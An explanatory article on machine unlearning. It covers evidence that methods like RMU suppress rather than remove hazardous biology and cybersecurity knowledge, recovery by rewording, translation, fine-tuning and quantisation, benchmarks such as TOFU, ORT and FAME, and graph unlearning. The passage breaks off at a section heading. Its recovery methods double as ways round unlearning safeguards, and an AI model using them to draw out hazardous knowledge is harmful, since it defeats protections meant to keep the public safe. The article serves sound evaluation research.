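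The methods that score best on the standard test behave like a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that changes a model's behaviour. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity. According to Infobae, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text after unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. This adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. RMU's loss rewards almost exactly this behaviour.

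Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's internal state in a common direction across cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. The direction is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers to hundreds of them, and the answers must have already been in the model. If these percentages count the same questions as the main result, the K-FADE and CUT models were below half before the intervention. They then weren't among the 14 models counted as still having most of the knowledge, and the actual number is probably higher.

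With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning), the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it close to the output. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times more active, or several hundred times more active with TAR. This also makes the model perform worse on text unrelated to hacking.

One might expect late suppression from the losses these methods use, because they measure only the probability of the output. A change in the last few layers can lower that probability as effectively as a change anywhere else. Once the probability is low, changing the layers that retrieved the fact would improve the loss little or not at all.

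In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning brought back some of the lost answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The restored neurons may have held some of the original knowledge, but most of what came back was probably stored in other neurons. In the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, making a model lose a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 凤凰网, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions.

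In a deeper intervention from the same companion study, researchers disabled the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges is a plausible guess from the remaining clues, much like the false answers a retrained model gives about TOFU's missing authors.

The trigger-like methods score best, I think, because they only have to recognise the subject. The WMDP questions cover facts that the forget texts may not state, so a method that erased only the contents of those texts would leave the model able to answer the rest. Li and colleagues present RMU as overcoming the difficulty of an incomplete forget set. I suspect it does so by teaching the model what hazardous text looks like, which takes far fewer examples than finding everything the model knows about the subject. Shone and Dunlap come close to this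 view. Infobae reports that they think a method that really removed the information might do poorly on today's tests, and that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set.

These results don't measure danger directly. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the 23 models could help somebody carry out an attack, and ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than writing working code. Suppression may still be useful in a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, where they can't change the neurons. But even there, suppression can fail. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in 84.3% of tests in the worst case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

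### Relearning some facts and recovering others

Another way to test whether knowledge is still in the weights is to train the model a little further and see what returns. But this training can also teach the model new information. If a model answers questions about viruses again after training on a virology textbook, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the book. Several tests that had found unlearning to be shallow put substantial new information into the model, a criticism Feng, Xu and colleagues make in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*.

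Deeb and Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, designed a test that largely avoids the problem. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then trained it on one part of the set and questioned it about the other. They chose the facts so that neither part could be inferred from the other.

One of the four datasets pairs random names with random years of birth. Suppose a model has unlearned that Anna Keller was born in 1951 and that Tom Reyes was born in 1978. Because the years are random, telling the model Keller's year again gives it no information about Reyes's. If it then also gives the correct year for Reyes, and for many other such people, the years must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

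They applied this test to RMU, to gradient ascent with a retain set, and to a method they call random incorrect answer. This last method trains the model on a plain sentence for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question, so for Keller it might train on sentences giving 1948, 1960 and 1937. It is random relabelling from image classification, with sentences in place of labels. The question supplies a short list of wrong answers, so the method doesn't have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

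凤凰网 reports that after training on some of the facts, accuracy on the others could return to 88% of its level before unlearning. For a model that originally scored 80%, that would be about 70%. The 88% figure is for facts learned in pretraining. The random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the models by fine-tuning, are a cleaner but less realistic test.

Recovery on this scale makes sense if unlearning suppressed all the facts through a shared mechanism. Training on Keller would then weaken the mechanism that also hides Reyes, just as removing one direction brought back answers to many different questions in the K-FADE and CUT models. If each fact had been erased separately, there would be no shared mechanism to weaken. Part of the recovery may also depend on the form of the training sentences, which is separate from whether the facts are stored.

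The criticism by Feng and colleagues still applies to many other relearning results, particularly on hazardous subjects. Facts about one virus often help with questions about another, so it is hard to construct two sets of facts that are as independent as random birthdays. A fair test would give the same extra training to a model that never had the knowledge. That model's gains would be new learning, and only the unlearned model's gains beyond that would be recovery.

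### Rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can also return without further training, when developers quantise the model. They often do this to save memory, storing each weight with fewer bits. Four-bit quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest of only 16 values.

Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning has moved one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. A move to 0.56 would still change the quantised weight, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6. Rounding introduces errors throughout the network, usually with little harm to what the model knows, but it may erase the small changes that hid a fact.

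A developer who unlearns carefully runs a greater risk of suppressing knowledge without removing it. A low learning rate and a strong retain loss protect the model's other abilities partly by keeping the weights close to their original values. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues more generally that most unlearning methods hardly change the weights, although removing a capability should require extensive reorganisation because a network stores it across the weights in whatever way was useful for prediction. Small changes are therefore a reason to suspect suppression, but they don't prove it, since ROME changes a fact by editing a single matrix.

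Measuring how much knowledge comes back after unlearning requires a reference model. When experimenters compress a model that has unlearned the texts in MUSE, an apparent recovery may reflect what the model read in pretraining rather than a failure of unlearning. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* therefore uses TOFU's invented authors and measures the average probability that the model gives to correct answers about the authors it was made to forget. A reference model that never trained on those authors scored 0.104, so a compressed model has recovered knowledge only to the extent that it scores above that.

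### Do image classifiers differ?

It is very easy to suppress a class in an image classifier by changing only the last layer. Lowering the bias term for "rocket" far enough stops the model from predicting that label, but the features in earlier layers stay intact, so anyone with the weights could recover the class by training a new last layer. Gradient ascent and relabelling do change the earlier layers, but their losses, like those used on text, measure only the output.

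*Source-Free Class Relearning* found traces of the forgotten class through relearning, and Safa and colleagues found them in membership inference scores after SCRUB. In both cases, accuracy on the class had already fallen to zero. These results suggest that such residues are common, so classifiers seem to have the same problem, which zero accuracy had hidden.

However, the return of a forgotten image class is weaker evidence than the return of a forgotten birthday that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. A network that has learned aeroplanes, bottles and skyscrapers has features for long shapes, pointed ends and bright sky, so a simple classifier trained on those features could probably recognise many rockets even if the network had never trained on one. If, for example, the classifier recognised 90% of rockets using the unlearned network's features and 70% using those of a network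 retrained without rockets, only the 20-point difference would come from the forgotten pictures. General knowledge doesn't reveal the birth year of a randomly named person, so in this respect language models allow a cleaner test than image classifiers.

Suppressed knowledge can also resurface in more ways in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier's user sees at most a probability for each label, and a suppressed label stays suppressed until somebody alters the network or trains another one on its features. A language model can receive the same question as a multiple-choice test, as a sentence to complete or as part of a longer conversation, and suppression that works for one format may not work for another. Classifiers had this problem before language models did, but it caused much less visible harm when the only output was a label.

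### Making the forgetting last

Researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse in three quite different ways. The least disruptive of them is sharpness-aware training, which keeps the ordinary losses but asks for a solution that survives small changes to the weights. If $\ell_F$ is a forgetting loss such as NPO's, which is low when the model has forgotten, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_F(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_R(\theta).$$

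The inner part finds the change $\delta$, no longer than $\rho$, that would do most to bring the knowledge back. Training then lowers the loss at that worst point. Suppose a one-weight model has a forgetting loss of 0.1 at $\theta = 2$ but 3.0 at $\theta = 1.9$, while at $\theta = 5$ the loss is 0.3 and never exceeds 0.4 nearby. Ordinary training would favor $\theta = 2$ because the loss there is lower, but sharpness-aware training would favor $\theta = 5$ because a small change to the weight there doesn't undo the forgetting.

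Fan and colleagues, who had developed SimNPO, applied this idea to language models in 2025 and reported better resistance to relearning. One extra gradient step approximates the worst change, so each update on the forget set takes about twice the computation. That is manageable, but the method protects only against weight changes up to size $\rho$, and someone who trains the model for longer will move the weights further than that. The objective doesn't require the knowledge to be removed, so recovering it may just take a larger change to the weights.

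A second approach changes which internal representations the update targets. When a model processes a sentence about a virus, most of its internal state represents features the sentence shares with other text, such as grammar and general biology. An ordinary unlearning step mostly disrupts these shared representations. This makes the model worse at other tasks, and further training on almost any text repairs the damage and also restores the forgotten fact.

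The remedy is to collapse the shared representations before computing the update. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum of products $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, identifies the common part of each. If $P_a$ and $P_g$ project onto those common directions, the update uses

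$$\sum (I-P_g)\,g\,\big((I-P_a)\,a\big)^\top.$$

If an activation is (10, 1) and its first number reflects general content, the update uses only (0, 1). ROME's matrix $C^{-1}$ similarly reduces an edit's effect on directions that are common in ordinary text.

The method's developers used it to unlearn WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the model to recover them. They report that after this attack, the drop in accuracy from before unlearning was 80 times as large as with the best competing method on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are hard to interpret because if the competing method lowered accuracy by half a point, 80 times as much would be 40 points, and a slightly different baseline would change the ratio enormously. The model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.1%. The method took under three seconds of GPU time per fact, or less than an hour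 for 1,000 facts, but someone still has to list the facts to unlearn.

In distillation, the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original network, then trains a new, randomly initialized network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network starts without the knowledge to be forgotten, unlike the student in the incompetent-teacher method.

In one experiment, researchers started with a model trained on both the retain set and the forget set. They trained it to copy a reference model, which had been retrained without the forget set, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then taught the models the forgotten skill, the copy learned it much faster than the reference. It also learned much faster than a student that had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, which shows how much the starting weights matter. A model can therefore match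 the reference's outputs almost perfectly and still contain knowledge it was meant to lose. TOFU's forget quality metric compares only outputs, so it may miss this knowledge.

Distillation requires the student to learn everything else again. This takes a large part of the computation of a full training run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid, although a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one would need little extra computation. The student can also learn unwanted knowledge that remains in the outputs it copies. In the 14 models where the correct answer still had the highest probability on most questions, a student that learned to reproduce those probabilities could learn some of the answers too.

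## Whether forgetting extends to paraphrases and implied facts

A model trained on questions and answers to forget Stephen King may stop answering "When was Stephen King born?" but still pick the right year in a multiple-choice test. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use this example to argue that unlearning often removes one way of expressing a fact and leaves the others. The table gives seven ways to test whether a model knows that King was born in 1947. In this hypothetical case, the developer used only the first for unlearning.

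| Form | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Reworded question | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 |
| Fill-in sentence | Stephen King was born in the year ___. | 1947 |
| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A. 1945, B. 1947, C. 1949, D. 1951 | B |
| Translation | In welchem Jahr wurde Stephen King geboren? | 1947 |
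| Reversed question | Which American horror novelist was born in 1947? | Stephen King |
| Two-step question | How old was Stephen King on 1 January 2000? | 52 |

All seven depend on the same fact, but the model has to answer them with different tokens. A loss that makes "1947" less likely after the trained question doesn't directly affect the probability of "B", "52" or "Stephen King".

### Why classifier tests rarely raise the problem

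When a classifier is made to forget rockets, every rocket in the forget set and the test set is a small photograph, and the correct label is always "rocket". The test pictures are new, so these experiments do check whether forgetting generalises. But the classifier has only one output score for "rocket", and lowering it makes that label less likely for every picture at once. A language model has no single output for King's year of birth that could be lowered in the same way.

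The closest visual counterpart to a reworded question is an unusual view, such as a rocket seen from directly below, and the closest to a translation is a change of style, such as a pencil drawing. Foster and colleagues and Safa and colleagues ran their CIFAR tests on ordinary test pictures from the same dataset, so the results don't show how well forgetting holds for new views or styles. Multiple-choice and two-step questions have no counterpart, because a classifier's user can ask it only for a label. An image generator that takes text prompts falls in between, since people can describe a forgotten object in many ways.

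### How much each form forgets

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark, ORT, around 200 famous people whom the models knew from pretraining. It uses questions, fill-in sentences and multiple-choice items, plus questions that the model must answer one character at a time. Spelling out the answer matters because a model may store "author" as one token but need six other tokens to write a-u-t-h-o-r, and unlearning has not acted on those six.

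They tested four methods. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on ordinary prose about each person. Refusal training taught the model to answer questions with "I don't know", and DPO taught it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first for the people to be forgotten and then for those to be remembered.

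| Method | Question | Fill-in | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% / 8% | 49% / 21% | 20% / 8% | 15% / 4% |
| NPO | 47% / 6% | 53% / 21% | 20% / 7% | 17% / 5% |
| Refusal training | 58% / 48% | 34% / 29% | 6% / 5% | 19% / 14% |
| DPO | 49% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 4% / 1% | 12% / 6% |

Each method worked best on the form closest to its training text. The two methods trained on prose worked best on fill-in sentences, and the two trained on questions worked best on questions.

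The multiple-choice column makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is. The original model gave the right letter a probability of 71%, but random guessing would give it about 25% if there were four options. Gradient ascent removed 20% of the full probability, or 31% of the part above 25%, which is still well below the 49% it removed on fill-in sentences. Feng and colleagues also object that multiple-choice accuracy can reflect spurious correlations, and an item about King does narrow his birth year to four options.

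Refusal training had the largest effect on questions about forgotten people, lowering the probability of the answers by 58%, but it also lowered it by 48% for people the model was supposed to remember. It had mostly taught the model to refuse questions of that form. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the forgotten people and 72% for the others, so most of that effect was general damage. The same model had lost less than 4% on multiple-choice questions.

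The measured side effects also depend on the test's format. Refusal training and DPO barely changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice tests, but lowered the score on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer.

### Reworded and translated exam questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested rewording on models that had unlearned subject areas rather than facts about people. They used RMU and LLMU to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity or, in a separate experiment, ordinary biology from Wikipedia. They then altered the test questions by rewording them, translating them, or placing five answered questions from an MMLU subject before them.

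The table gives the results for Llama. The fourth column shows the most successful alteration for each model, and the last column shows the model's accuracy under that alteration, counting only the questions it answered.

| Subject and method | Original | Unlearned | Altered question | Altered, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 64.3% |
| Biology, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 42.4% |
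| Hazardous biology, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| Hazardous biology, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Cybersecurity, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% |

Doshi and Stickland's headline figure, a 1,750% increase, is LLMU's rise in accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned each method until accuracy on the unaltered questions fell below 20%, and a model can score that far below guessing only if it often gives no valid answer.

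The last column is therefore more informative. Dividing one accuracy by the other shows that after LLMU, Llama answered about 2% of the cybersecurity questions in their original form and 38% in the altered form. On the altered questions it answered, it was as accurate as the original model was on the whole test. Those may have been the easier questions, but it had evidently kept a lot of knowledge. After RMU, the model also answered more questions in the altered form, but only 27.4% of those answers were correct, hardly better than guessing.

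A further test indicates that RMU had not removed the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on general web text, after which the RMU model scored 72.0% on hazardous biology, slightly above its score before unlearning. General web text is unlikely to have taught it that much about the subject in so little training, so the model still had nearly all of the knowledge when it failed the altered questions. Reworded questions can therefore provide strong evidence that knowledge remains, but only weak evidence that it has been removed.

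### High forget quality and high recovery

TOFU's forget quality tests even fewer forms, since it rewords the true answer but keeps the question the model trained on. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, checked whether a good score on this measure holds when the question changes. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the study to a wider audience.

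The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and then made it forget two of those authors, who account for 40 questions. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, the last of which penalises the true answer and rewards plausible alternatives. Forget quality ranged from 0.765 for RMU to 0.999 for SimNPO, out of a best possible 1. When the researchers changed how they asked the questions, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses counted as revealing forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

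A second language model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. Across all 1,280 responses, these scores correlated strongly (0.92) with the overlap in wording between the response and the true answer. A person who checked ten responses without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a plausible but false answer as a success. In the third, it gave a real leak a score of 0.190, just below the threshold.

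A model retrained without the two authors would produce plausible false answers, so some of its responses would probably count as leaks too. Comparing the unlearned models with the original can't show how many. The paper's main example has a similar weakness. After SimNPO, the model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never trained on him might guess this from the surname.

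Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. The unlearned models stayed within 15 percentage points of the original model, and three of the four had forget-quality scores above 0.9. A score of 0.999 is also weaker evidence than it appears when it is based on only 40 questions.

### Does forgetting cross languages?

The result was very different when Gupta and colleagues simply translated the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) overlapped enough with the true answers to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

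These figures aren't comparable with the higher ones, because the experimenters measured these leaks by shared wording instead of using the judge. If the true answers were in English, a model could give the right answer in Arabic script and score zero. Knowing how often the original model answered correctly in each language would also help, because TOFU is in English and a small model fine-tuned on it may never have been able to answer in Hindi.

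The German figure is also odd because it was exactly 10% for all four methods, although they tended to leak on different questions in the English test. Perhaps the same four German questions counted as leaks each time, because their answers share names with the questions or are easy to guess.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each language has 200 fictional actors and film directors, with 20 facts about each person and one question per fact. Researchers can use it to compare how well unlearning works in different languages, but not to test whether forgetting in one language carries over to another, because no person appears in more than one language. Savelli and colleagues cite Choi, Min and Choo (2024), who found that unlearning a fact in one language doesn't necessarily remove it in others.

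One of their examples shows how a test can miss partial knowledge. The true birth date of a fictional actor, Monica Hughes, was 21 March 1987. After unlearning, a model gave 18 January 1987, which has the right year but the wrong day and month. One example could easily be a coincidence. But a test for the exact date would count this as forgotten, while the model would still correctly answer the two-step question about Hughes's age in 2000.

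### Training on one phrasing

The simplest explanation for these differences is that the unlearning loss covers only particular tokens in a particular context, so a method can do well on that loss while the other six forms still elicit the fact. Pretraining data usually states a fact in many wordings, so one phrasing covers only a small part of the contexts in which the model can produce it.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that sentence structure also affects which forgotten facts return after further training. They made a Llama-2-7B chat model forget ten TOFU authors by gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, the image-classifier method. They then tested it by giving an author's birthplace and date of birth and asking for the full name.

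Before the test, they trained the unlearned model a little further on one of two sets. The first had the same topic, with other questions about the same ten authors, such as where each was born. The second had the same structure, with questions asking for the full names of different authors whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they used

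$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of $s$ in characters. "Born in 1947" and "born in 1952" differ in two of 12 characters apart from the capital, which gives 0.83 if one ignores it. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same structure and 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

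Under all three methods, training on the set with the same structure restored more names than training on the set with the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic set restored no names even with long training, while the same-structure set restored names after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent and NPO did, but its effect was also the easiest to reverse, and the same-structure set brought the forgotten names back completely. That set contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so their names must still have been in the weights.

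An earlier benchmark, BLUR, attributed this kind of relearning mostly to a shared topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR trained for one pass through sets of different sizes, so the larger sets gave the model more updates. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the placeholder text's similar score on the character measure, but the result fits equally well with the simpler view that almost any further training can undo suppression.

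### Facts stored in two directions

In the experiment with the ten authors, the reversal curse probably also explains part of the advantage of shared structure. A language model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The set with the same topic goes from a name to a birthplace, but the test goes from a birthplace and date to a name. The set with shared structure, like the test, goes from a description to a name.

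According to Geva and colleagues, the model retrieves facts about a subject when it processes the subject's name. The reversed question doesn't contain the name "King", so the model has to produce it from "horror novelist" and "1947". The two questions may rely on different weights, in which case unlearning the answer to the first could leave the model able to answer the second.

A developer would therefore have to unlearn both directions and test both. ORT has no reversed questions, and FAME has only one question for each fact, so neither benchmark can show whether a method has removed a fact in both directions. The reversal curse also helps the developer in some cases, since the model may never have learned the reverse of a little-known fact. For example, it may be unable to name a private person from a date of birth, because few documents introduce a private person that way.

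### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a developer deleted King's birth year in every wording and direction, the model could still infer it from other facts. Suppose it retains the facts that King was 26 when his novel *Carrie* came out in early April 1974 and that his birthday is in September. He must then have been born between April 1947 and April 1948, and the only September in that period is in 1947. The two-step question instead requires the model to derive another fact from the birth year.

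Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used large encyclopedic datasets to test whether a model could still infer facts it was meant to have forgotten. They considered which related facts the model retained and its confidence in them, and used another language model as judge. They found that related knowledge can make unlearning much less effective, even when the fact itself seems to be gone.

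Related facts mattered even when the model was unsure of them. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to Stephen King's correct age when *Carrie* appeared and 80% to his correct birth month. If the two are independent, the probability that both are right is 48%, so the model could infer his birth year, 1947, about half the time. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* concludes that tests should include such weak associations.

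Such inferences are compatible with data removal, since a model retrained without King's biography could still make them by combining facts from book reviews. If the aim is to remove the fact itself, the developer has to decide which other facts to remove with it. Deleting everything that might hint at a birth year would delete most of a biography.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, looked at text that is related to the forget set without repeating it, as fan fiction is to a novel. To generate such text automatically, they simulated a short round of training on the forget set and sampled passages that the model became more confident about. They then altered these passages to move them further from the original text in embedding space, where similar texts lie close together.

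They ran NPO and RMU on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B to make the models forget a fantasy novel dataset, toxic comments and material on biological weapons. They computed seven measures of unlearning on both the forget set and the derived text, and counted a measure as inconsistent if its two averages differed by more than half the pooled standard deviation.

The measures were inconsistent in 61.1% of cases, mostly because they rated the derived text as less thoroughly forgotten. This supports the idea that measures computed only on the forget set overstate how much was forgotten. But such measures can also differ between two kinds of text in a model that has learned neither, so a difference after unlearning is informative only when compared with the scores from before. Jia and colleagues apply their criticism only to removing knowledge, not to the narrower aim of removing particular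 data.

### Changing who the model thinks the question is about

Four of the seven forms in the table above have the answer "1947", and the other three need different tokens. All the forms except the reversed question contain the name "Stephen King". Ye and colleagues rely on the shared name in their own method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which changes how the model represents the name instead of suppressing each possible answer.

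Like ROME, ROCR edits one matrix in a feed-forward layer. It averages the layer's activations at the last token of the name over five sentences to get a key that stands for King. Let $v_f$ be the layer's usual output for that key, $h_f$ the internal state that represents King, and $h_t$ the state that represents a replacement, such as Donald Trump. The new output is

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f).$$

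Because the layer adds its output to the state, this change turns the state for King into the state for Trump. If $h_f$ is (5, 3), $h_t$ is (1, 4) and $v_f$ is (2, 1), the new output is (−2, 2), and the state moves by (−4, 1) to (1, 4). The edit also avoids directions that the layer uses for other text. The developer estimates these directions once, from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and each edit then takes seconds.

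A model with this edit should answer the trained question with 1946, Trump's year of birth, and the two-step question with 53. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probability of the right answer fell by 71% for questions, 60% for fill-in sentences, 25% for multiple choice and 29% for spelled-out answers. These were the largest falls for each form. The probability fell by no more than 8% in any form for the people the model was meant to remember.

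The results still depend heavily on the form of the question. After the edit, the model still assigned a probability of 54% to the correct letter in multiple-choice questions, far above guessing. The edit should have almost no effect on the reversed question, because that question doesn't contain the name, and a name written in another script might also produce a different key. The edit only directs the model to somebody else's facts and leaves the information about King in place.

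### Training on many phrasings

The more obvious remedy is to include many forms of each question in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions with varied sentence structures before unlearning. They report that this suppressed relearning, made forgetting faster and reduced the usual loss of general performance.

The last claim is surprising because more thorough forgetting usually does more damage, but it has a plausible explanation. With one template, every update acts on both the fact and the template, which the model still needs for people it should remember. Suppose each update has a part of size 1 that affects the fact and a part of size 3 that affects the wording. If nine phrasings have wording parts at right angles to one another, averaging the nine updates leaves the fact part at 1 and shrinks the wording part to $3/\sqrt{9} = 1$. A larger share of each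 step then goes into forgetting the fact. Real phrasings share many words, so the benefit would be smaller.

Replacing one phrasing with another seems to matter less. *Noisy But Forgotten*, a 2025 workshop paper summarised by the blogger martinyeung (2026), in *[論文學習]LLM 遺忘機制對真實世界擾動資料的穩健性研究*, tested RMU and NPO on WMDP and MUSE with rewritten forget texts. Both methods worked about as well as with the originals and did little additional harm to general performance. The paper attributes this to rewriting preserving the parts of the text that drive forgetting. This explanation fits RMU, which learns to recognise a subject, better than it fits a method that lowers the probability of a single answer. The result doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who used several structures together.

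Varied wording is easy to add when the answer stays the same, but the other forms are harder to include without damaging other knowledge. Unlearning the multiple-choice item by gradient ascent would lower the probability of "B", which is the right answer to many unrelated questions. Unlearning the reversed question would lower the probability of "Stephen King", a name the model may still need when asked who wrote *Carrie*. For two-step questions, nobody could list every calculation that uses 1947. Xu and colleagues point out that matching the retrained reference on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish exact unlearning.

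FAME shows that facts about one person can be hard to separate, even in a single format. One of its tests asks the model to forget some facts about each actor, such as an address, and keep the rest. Savelli and colleagues used gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the overlap with the true answers fell from about 79 to 65 on the facts to forget and to 64 on the facts to keep, so the forgetting wasn't selective. On a Llama model with three billion weights, the scores were 40 on the facts to forget and 47 on the facts to keep, compared with 30 and 51 for a retrained reference.

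A developer who adds more forms to the forget set should probably add the same forms to the retain set. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse or fail on anything in those forms, as it did after refusal training.

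## Unlearning in graph models

A language model can infer a forgotten birth year from other facts it retains. Graph neural networks have a similar problem, but it is easier to study because their training data lists the connections between examples. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a common test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 keywords it contains, and the network classifies the papers into seven research fields. Other graph networks predict missing edges, such as likely friendships, or label whole graphs, such as molecules.

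### Message passing

A graph neural network computes a representation of each node from the node and its neighbours, a process called message passing. As Fan, Ai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *OpenGU*, each node $v$ starts with its own features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. Every layer then combines the neighbours' representations into a message and uses it to update the node:

$$m_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_v^{(k)}\big),$$

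where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours. If AGG takes the average and the neighbours have the values 2, 4 and 9, the message is 5. Without the third neighbour it would be 3.

People can ask for the deletion of a node, an edge or a feature. When somebody closes a social media account, the operator has to remove a node, with its features and all its edges. When two users want to hide that they know each other, the operator has to remove only the edge between them. A hospital may have to remove one feature, such as a diagnosis. *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025) points out that removing a feature leaves all the connections in place but changes the values that travel along them.

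Suppose a two-layer network has to forget a node with 10 neighbours, each of which has 9 other neighbours. In the first layer, the node's features enter the representations of its 10 neighbours. In the second, those neighbours pass them on to 90 more nodes. Deleting the node therefore changes up to 100 other representations, or fewer if the neighbours have neighbours in common. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used type, the effect can reach one step further because the network scales each message by the sender's number of edges, which falls by one for all 10 neighbours.

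Deleting a picture removes one term from an image classifier's training loss, but deleting a node with 100 neighbors from a one-layer graph network's training data also changes up to 100 other terms, because the network uses the node's features to classify its neighbors. Gradient ascent on the node's own label doesn't account for those changes. If the request is to delete an edge from a network that classifies nodes, there is no term to remove, because edges have no labels.

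Graphs also have an advantage over pictures because the network uses the graph again whenever it makes a prediction. The operator can delete the node from the graph and immediately get all 100 representations without it, so only the node's influence on the weights remains.

### GraphEraser: shards that follow the graph

In *Graph Unlearning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted sharded training to graphs. In sharded training, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard contained the deleted example. A random split works for images, but if a developer divided the citation graph Cora at random into 20 equal shards, only about one citation in 20 would connect two papers in the same shard, and the models would lose the rest.

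Their method, GraphEraser, keeps connected nodes together. An existing algorithm for finding communities does this too, but it produced shards of between 2 and 113 papers on Cora, and a deleted paper is most likely to be in a large shard, which takes longest to retrain. GraphEraser therefore limits the size of each shard:

1. Assign the nodes to shards at random.
2. For each node, count its neighbours in every shard.
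3. Start with the highest counts and move each node to the shard where it has most neighbours, unless that shard is full.
4. Repeat until no node moves, or for at most 30 rounds.

A second version groups nodes by the representations that a trained network gives them, so it also takes the nodes' features into account. GraphEraser then trains one model per shard and learns how much weight to give each model's prediction.

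For single deletions, this was about 4 times as fast as retraining on Cora and 36 times as fast on Physics, a network of 34,493 authors. The unlearning is still approximate, because the deleted node helped determine the shards. Chen and colleagues argue that the law doesn't require a new partition, just as a search engine can remove a result without rerunning its ranking algorithm.

### Certified graph unlearning and GIF: counting the neighbours' losses

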